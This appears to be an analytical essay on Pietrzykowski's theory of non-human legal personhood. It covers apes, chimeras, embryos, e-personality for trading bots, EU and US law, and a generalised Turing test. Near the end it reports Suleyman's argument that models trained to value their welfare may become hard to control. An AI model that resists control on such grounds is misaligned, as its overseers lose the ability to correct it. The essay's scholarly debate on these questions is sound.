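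On 21 October 2015, Judge Elena Liberatori in Buenos Aires ruled that an orangutan called Sandra was a "non-human person" with rights of her own. The judge pointed out that Argentina's animal protection law already describes a mistreated animal as a "victim". She found that the zoo had denied Sandra enough space, privacy and freedom to choose where to be, and ordered experts to work out the best conditions Sandra could realistically have. She also held that treating an ape like a human being could violate the ape's rights.

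Pietrzykowski objects that supporters of such rulings often don't explain what kind of person they have in mind. They cite companies as existing non-human persons, but their reasons for recognizing apes are moral, so an ape would have to be a natural person. That would challenge the foundations of current law, unlike recognizing one more company. Under his rules, Liberatori could have treated Sandra as a non-personal subject and ordered the same improvements.

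Chimeras are harder to classify. *Human/Non-Human Chimeras*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, concentrates on animals given human stem cells or cells derived from them. By 2005, researchers had grown working human neurons in the brains of mice. Pietrzykowski thinks such small changes raise no legal difficulty, because a mouse with some human cells is still a mouse. But if scientists altered an animal so much that nobody could say which species it belonged to, current law could treat it only as a full person or as laboratory material. Misclassification would do less harm under inclusive humanism, because a sentient chimera would still have some legal protection.

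Someone would still have to prove that a chimera was self-aware. Pietrzykowski lists behaviour that would count as evidence, such as solving new problems, acting with a high degree of independence and communicating, and proposes judging it by a generalised version of the Turing test. He does not say how strong the evidence must be or which authority would decide. These details matter because the chimera might live in a laboratory whose owners had good reason to oppose its claim to personhood.

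Cyborgs worry Pietrzykowski less, since they start life as human beings and usually keep their minds. No single implant seems to make someone a different kind of being, just as replacing one plank didn't make the ship of Theseus a different ship. But if so much of a woman's body and brain were artificial that a court no longer considered her biologically human, she would still be a person only because of her capacities. If she then developed dementia, she could lose that status, while a neighbour with the same illness and an ordinary body would keep it. Pietrzykowski could avoid this result by making human origin sufficient for personhood, whatever happened to the body later.

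### Embryos and the permanently unconscious

Lawyers today generally classify an embryo either as a person with a right to life or as a piece of tissue. Pietrzykowski thinks this choice pushes people to extremes. Some may support personhood from conception mainly because they cannot accept that a human embryo is a thing. Non-personal status would be a compromise in which the embryo's interests count but can be outweighed. He would consider the same status for embryos outside the body, and for unfertilised eggs or stem cells that scientists have stimulated to develop.

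The question has practical importance in the United States, where, as Kurki notes, states gained much more freedom to decide the status of embryos and foetuses after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022. A middle status might appeal to moderates. But committed opponents of abortion would reply that a right to life is worth little if other rights can outweigh it, and supporters of abortion rights would fear giving courts anything to weigh against the woman's interests.

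The larger problem is that an early embryo feels nothing, whereas animals would receive the proposed status because they are sentient. Pietrzykowski replies that sentience is not decisive for human organisms, because the purpose here is to avoid reducing a human being to a thing. He would respect whatever interests one can rationally attribute to the embryo, and he bases these on dignity. Yet in his 2021 article he calls dignity "a kind of modern and secular spell". He recognises two important moral divides there, based on whether a being can feel and whether it can act morally, and an early embryo can do neither.

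The essay quoted in *Species Rights* offers a different basis, under which a human organism qualifies as a non-personal subject if it has the potential to become sentient or was sentient in the past. This does not rely on dignity, but a being that may have interests one day does not have them yet. A pig embryo can also develop into a sentient animal, but Pietrzykowski gives it no such status because he judges non-humans by their actual capacities.

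Anencephalic infants are a harder case because they have never been sentient and never will be. They therefore fail the test of potential, although Pietrzykowski names them among those whom the new status could help. The Polish essay solves this by never allowing a human organism to be a thing, but it is also inconsistent. It makes every human being a person until brain death, yet suggests non-personal status for anencephalic infants and for patients who have permanently lost consciousness but whose brain stems still work. The law now generally counts those patients as persons, so moving them to a weaker status would reduce the protection of some human beings, which Pietrzykowski says his reform must not do.

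Embryos fit the proposal only if "non-personal subject" can mean either a sentient being with its own interests or a human organism that society refuses to treat as a thing. A legislator may have good reasons to protect both, but the reasons for protecting a pig do not support protecting an embryo.

### Does equality justify a double standard?

Pietrzykowski concedes that his position still favours humans, and describes it as species chauvinism reduced to a minimum. Under it, an ape needs certain abilities to be a person but a human does not, so an ape may have a lower status than a human who is much less aware of the world. *Against "Humanism"* defines speciesism as the view that personhood should depend "wholly or in part" on species. His inclusive humanism fits this definition, even though he rejects the stronger claim that only humans could be persons.

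He accepts this remaining chauvinism as necessary to avoid the risks of neutralism. He argues that a simple rule without exceptions protects vulnerable people from the mistakes and prejudices of whoever would otherwise assess them. This is a strong argument for making human personhood impossible to rebut, and it is better than the appeal to power that he rejects, because he does not claim that human DNA makes anyone more valuable.

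It does much less to justify a stricter test for apes. If a court recognised Kanzi as a person, every newborn would still be one. Most personal rights would be useless to an animal, but they are equally useless to a newborn, so this doesn't justify a stricter test either. To connect equality with the exclusion of apes, Pietrzykowski would have to show that people who grant apes the status of infants may come to value infants less. *Rethinking Human Rights for a More Than Human World* makes this fear somewhat plausible, since it describes how human rights theorists have based human dignity on the distance between humans and animals. But he offers no evidence for this psychological prediction beyond the history of eugenics. The fear would also count, though less strongly, against giving animals the status he proposes.

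Published criticism of *Personhood Beyond Humanism* is scarce, although its publisher had counted 20 citations by 2024. No full review of the 2018 book seems to exist; the reviews by Wookey and Zibner concern the earlier collection with Kurki. The most direct academic challenge is Folková's *Negotiating Personhood Beyond the Human* (2025), which responds to Pietrzykowski's 2017 work. Folková argues that he and Kurki remain human-centred because they merely extend humanist ideals, such as rationality, subjective feeling and individualism, to other beings. She explores an alternative based on the work of the French philosopher Bruno Latour and the anthropologist Guido Sprenger. On this view, the same entity may be a person in one situation and a thing in another, depending on its relations and on whether others recognise it as communicating.

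Folková is right that Pietrzykowski looks for traits that people first valued in themselves. But pain matters to a pig whether or not humans feel it too, so the test's human origin does not make it arbitrary. She also says he would extend personhood only to vertebrates, but he keeps most vertebrates below the level of persons and leaves personhood open to chimeras and machines. Folková presents her alternative only as a thought experiment. If legislators adopted it, a patient who could no longer communicate might depend on other people's willingness to see them as a person, which Pietrzykowski's rule for human beings is meant to prevent.

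## Artificial agents: personality as a legal tool and as a moral claim

Pietrzykowski leaves open the possibility that machines could be legal persons, but much of what he writes about them concerns how the law should settle who pays when a program makes a decision nobody foresaw and someone loses money. He separates this practical question from the moral question of whether a program could have interests. A legislator could make a program a legal person to solve the practical problem without believing that it has a mind.

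Pietrzykowski places artificial agents on a scale from automatic to fully autonomous. Automatic devices repeat a fixed sequence when something triggers them. Autonomic agents, in the middle, pursue goals that people set but choose the means themselves, and some improve their choices by learning. A fully autonomous agent would choose its own goals as well as the means to them.

Trading programs are his main example. By 2016 they made more than half of the trades in some parts of the stock market. He blames their reactions to one another for the "flash crash" of 2010, when New York shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes, for no clear economic reason, and then recovered.

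The law does not recognise such programs as actors. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Hong Kong law allows a company to sit on the board of a private company. But VITAL was not a legal subject of any kind, so its appointment had no legal effect.

### Who pays for a bad trade?

Suppose a grain dealer uses a trading bot and sets aside €50,000 for its trades. The bot reacts to a false news report and agrees to sell wheat so cheaply that the deal will cost the dealer €80,000. The buyer has already resold the wheat and will lose the same amount if the dealer doesn't deliver. Neither has been careless. Pietrzykowski's 2016 essay discusses four ways of treating the bot.

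Existing law would treat it as a tool that carries its user's messages, much like email. The dealer would be bound by the sale and lose the whole €80,000. Pietrzykowski accepts that the law can do this by treating the use of a bot as blanket consent to whatever it agrees to. But the consent becomes more fictional as bots make decisions that their users neither know about nor could predict. The philosopher Andreas Matthias calls this problem the responsibility gap. When an agent causes harm that nobody behind it could have controlled or foreseen, it is hard to justify blaming any of them. Ziemianin (2021), in *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence. Future or utopia?*, points out that the civil law's rules on fault and risk predate artificial intelligence.

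The law could instead treat the bot as a representative, like an employee with the power to sign contracts. If the dealer had authorised sales only above a certain price, the dealer could refuse this one, and the buyer would lose €80,000. The buyer might claim against the manufacturer or distributor, but Pietrzykowski doubts this would work well in practice. Treating the bot as a representative would also require giving it some legal capacity, since a mere thing cannot represent anyone.

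A third model comes from Roman law. A master could let a slave manage a fund, called a *peculium*, and people who dealt with the slave could claim against that fund but not against the rest of the master's property. The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has proposed something similar for artificial agents. If a dealer's agent had a fund of €50,000 and a buyer had a claim for €80,000, the buyer would receive €50,000 and lose the other €30,000. The fund would still belong to the dealer, who would lose no more than €50,000.

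The last possibility is e-personality. The bot would be a juristic person with its own assets, and an official register would show its user, its manufacturer and its available funds. The bot itself would owe the buyer €80,000 but could pay only €50,000. Pietrzykowski leaves open whether the user or manufacturer should have to cover the rest.

| How the law treats the bot | Dealer pays | Bot pays | Buyer loses |
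|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | €80,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Representative, acting within its authority | €80,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Representative, exceeding its authority | Nothing | Nothing | €80,000 |
| Agent with a *peculium* | €50,000, from the fund | Nothing | €30,000 |
| E-person | Nothing more | €50,000 | €30,000 |
| E-person whose user must cover any shortfall | €30,000 | €50,000 | Nothing |

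Someone has to provide an e-person's money. If the dealer did so, both sides would be in the same position as under the *peculium*, unless the law added further liability. Pietrzykowski thinks that such arrangements would balance risks more fairly than unlimited liability, which might discourage people from using the technology. But a dealer who keeps all the profits and can lose only €50,000 also has a reason to let the bot take large risks.

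Compulsory insurance could protect both sides without creating a new kind of person. The dealer would owe the full €80,000 as the user of a tool, and the insurer would pay it. A register doesn't require personality either, since states register cars. Pietrzykowski mentions strict liability only in a parenthesis, though it makes someone pay regardless of fault. He calls it legally simple but inefficient and unsuited to artificial agents, "for various reasons" (in translation) that he doesn't give. This is a serious gap in his case for e-personality, because strict liability is the main alternative.

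### Solum's objections

E-personality would leave juridical humanism intact, because legislators would create e-persons, like companies, only to serve human interests.

Pietrzykowski uses this point to answer three objections that the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum discussed in a 1992 essay. The first is that only human beings can really be persons. Pietrzykowski replies that this assumes what it should prove, and that companies and funds are legal persons without being human. The second is that a machine would lack something essential, such as consciousness, and could at best simulate it. He replies that this might be a reason to deny it the status of a natural person, but companies are juristic persons without being conscious. The third relies on John Locke's idea that people naturally own what they make. Pietrzykowski answers that a juristic person can be someone's property and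 still own property itself, just as a company owns property even though its shareholders can sell the company.

These answers succeed, but rather easily, because Solum was discussing whether an AI could claim constitutional rights for its own sake. He considered a practical role separately, using the example of an AI that manages a trust. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor summarise his two main concerns about this role: whether anyone could hold the AI accountable for wrongdoing, and whether it could exercise judgement when something unforeseen happened. Both apply to the grain dealer's bot. Its fund meets the concern about accountability only up to €50,000, and its reaction to the false report is a failure of judgement. Pietrzykowski addresses neither concern in his discussion of Solum.

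### What legislators have done

The European Parliament took up a similar idea soon after Pietrzykowski's essay appeared. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, which *Tool or Colleague?* quotes, it suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". According to Novelli and colleagues, 156 experts from 14 countries opposed the proposal in an open letter. Critics argued that its supporters had exaggerated the responsibility gap and that manufacturers could use their robots to avoid responsibility. The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because a company usually pools the money and work of people with a common purpose, and a robot need not.

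An expert group appointed by the European Commission also rejected the idea. It recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, compulsory insurance, and a duty to record what a system does. If the records were missing, the burden of proof would move to the operator. The EU's AI Act and revised Product Liability Directive then treated AI as a product. Novelli and colleagues think these rules arguably ended the proposal's chances.

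The EU's revised product liability directive offers an alternative to e-personality for physical accidents, but not for trading programs, which were Pietrzykowski's main example. It helps a cyclist injured by a defective self-driving car. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the wheat buyer would get nothing under it, and the dispute would return to ordinary contract law.

Some American politicians want to exclude AI personhood explicitly. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* describes a Utah measure that bars state officials from granting AI personhood in any form and also rules out personhood for animals. Because the measure concerns personhood, it might still leave room for a status like Pietrzykowski's non-personal subject. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law under which AI could not be a person or be used as a shield from criminal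 liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Her bill addresses the same fear that critics of the European proposal had.

Courts are unlikely to recognise AI systems as persons without legislation. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that the law has classed AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed their status. Novelli and colleagues cite a study of American cases in which a basis in statute was the most common condition for recognising an artificial person, at 45 per cent. Some critics still expect pressure for recognition to grow. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, warns that American lawyers could build a plausible case for AI personhood by analogy with the rights of corporations.

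The Polish lawyers Księżak and Wojtczak (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity*, consider some form of legal subjecthood for AI inevitable, but would limit it to activities in which the system's social role justifies it. This fits Pietrzykowski's definition of a subject, which requires the capacity for at least one kind of right or duty. A trading bot, for example, could be a subject only in contract law.

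### Machines before animals?

Pietrzykowski repeatedly cites Rafał Michalczak's work on software agents. In the 2017 collection that Pietrzykowski edited with Kurki, Michalczak made the bolder prediction that software agents would win recognition before animals, because recognising them would be useful to people. He accepted that the moral arguments for animals were stronger, since no machine was yet intelligent enough to deserve personhood. He also thought that recognising software agents would help animals. Wookey quotes him as saying that "every crack in the system would be beneficial for both points of view", meaning the defence of nature and of artificial minds.

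Animals have so far come closer to legal personhood than machines have. Argentine courts have recognised two apes as persons, while the nearest equivalent for a machine is the citizenship that Saudi Arabia gave a robot called Sophia in 2017, which Novelli and colleagues describe as largely symbolic. Pietrzykowski's own analysis also gives a reason to doubt that e-persons would help animals. If e-personality leaves juridical humanism intact, it does little to open personhood to animals. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and this has not made it noticeably easier for animals to gain that status.

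### The generalised Turing test

Pietrzykowski thinks an artificial agent could have interests of its own only if it were conscious, at least in the sense of having an elementary first-person point of view. To decide whether an agent has one, he adapts Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation whether a machine or a human is answering.

His argument starts from the fact that nobody can observe another mind directly. People infer from others' behaviour that they have beliefs, feelings and intentions, and they do the same with animals. An unbiased observer should therefore draw the same conclusion from the same behaviour, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Under the generalised Turing test, an observer attributes a mind to a being when that is the best available explanation of all its observable behaviour. Conversation counts as evidence, and so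 might avoiding danger, repairing damage or solving an unfamiliar problem.

This is fairer than saying that machines can only simulate minds, because a sceptic could say the same about a neighbour. But people have evidence about their neighbours besides behaviour. They know that their neighbours have brains like their own and did not learn to talk about pain by processing billions of sentences. A language model trained on human writing would produce fluent descriptions of pain whether or not it felt any. Anyone applying the test properly therefore has to weigh the model's training against felt pain as explanations for those descriptions. For present systems, the test may well give no clear answer.

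Pietrzykowski does not always keep to this standard. His signs of a non-human person include communication good enough to convince people strongly enough that the being is conscious. Such a conviction is weak evidence, as one of his own examples shows. On the dating site Ashley Madison, bots ran most of the supposedly female profiles and corresponded with interested users. He also expects elderly patients to become attached to the robots that look after them, and says the moral question may arise to some extent whether or not the machines are really conscious.

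This is plausible as a prediction about politics, since voters who believe that their companions suffer may demand protection for them. But it would be a mistake to use it as a criterion for legal status. A company could design a robot to convince people that it suffers, while hardly anyone is convinced that a cod does, even though Pietrzykowski considers cod sentient.

The essay is also unclear about which status a successful agent would get. Pietrzykowski first includes advanced agents among possible non-personal subjects, by which he means beings whose behaviour suggests abilities comparable to a human person's. Shortly afterwards, he describes non-human persons in almost the same way. Inclusive humanism counts any being with a person's capacities as a person, so the second classification must be right.

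Pietrzykowski's categories suit animals, which may feel pain without being able to reason like a person, but they are harder to apply to software. Software could come to plan and converse before there is any good sign that it feels. It would then have many of the abilities he looks for in a person but might lack the sentience that even a non-personal subject needs.

### A decade later

Pietrzykowski assumed in 2016 that artificial agents were narrow AI, each built for a particular kind of problem, with no realistic prospect of full autonomy. He expected any broader abilities to come from combining many specialised modules. Instead, developers trained general-purpose models, and a single model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

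METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that the length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. On a separate set of new, harder tasks, public models reach up to 27 hours.

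People set these tasks, so the results do not show that models choose their own goals. In Pietrzykowski's terms, the models are still autonomic. But an agent that does work that would take a person more than three working days makes many choices its user never sees, so his practical question is more pressing. His fear that unlimited liability would hold the technology back seems less justified, because agents have spread without e-personality.

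He seems to have published nothing substantial on artificial agents since the 2018 book. A 2023 biography lists one later book, on naturalism in legal science, and his recent articles concern animals. The Trieste Next festival programme describes his talk on 27 September 2026 as covering animal minds and non-human legal personhood, and doesn't mention AI. His views on machines therefore date from before the current generation of language models.

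Those models have made his moral question a public dispute. *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Observing more of the models' behaviour is unlikely to settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what explains that behaviour.

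*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (TechSpot, 2026) reports Suleyman's further argument that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. Such training would also make a model's later statements about its welfare less useful as evidence. Training a model to deny having feelings would likewise make its denials less useful.

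Pietrzykowski's scheme offers little guidance for a being that may or may not be sentient. He rejected a Finnish proposal to presume that every animal is sentient until science shows otherwise, and the same reasoning would count against presuming that software is sentient. Anthropic has been more cautious, banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models in extreme cases, while still allowing research. The ban resembles the right to be taken into account, because it forbids harm that serves no good purpose. But it is a company's rule for its customers and gives the models no legal right.
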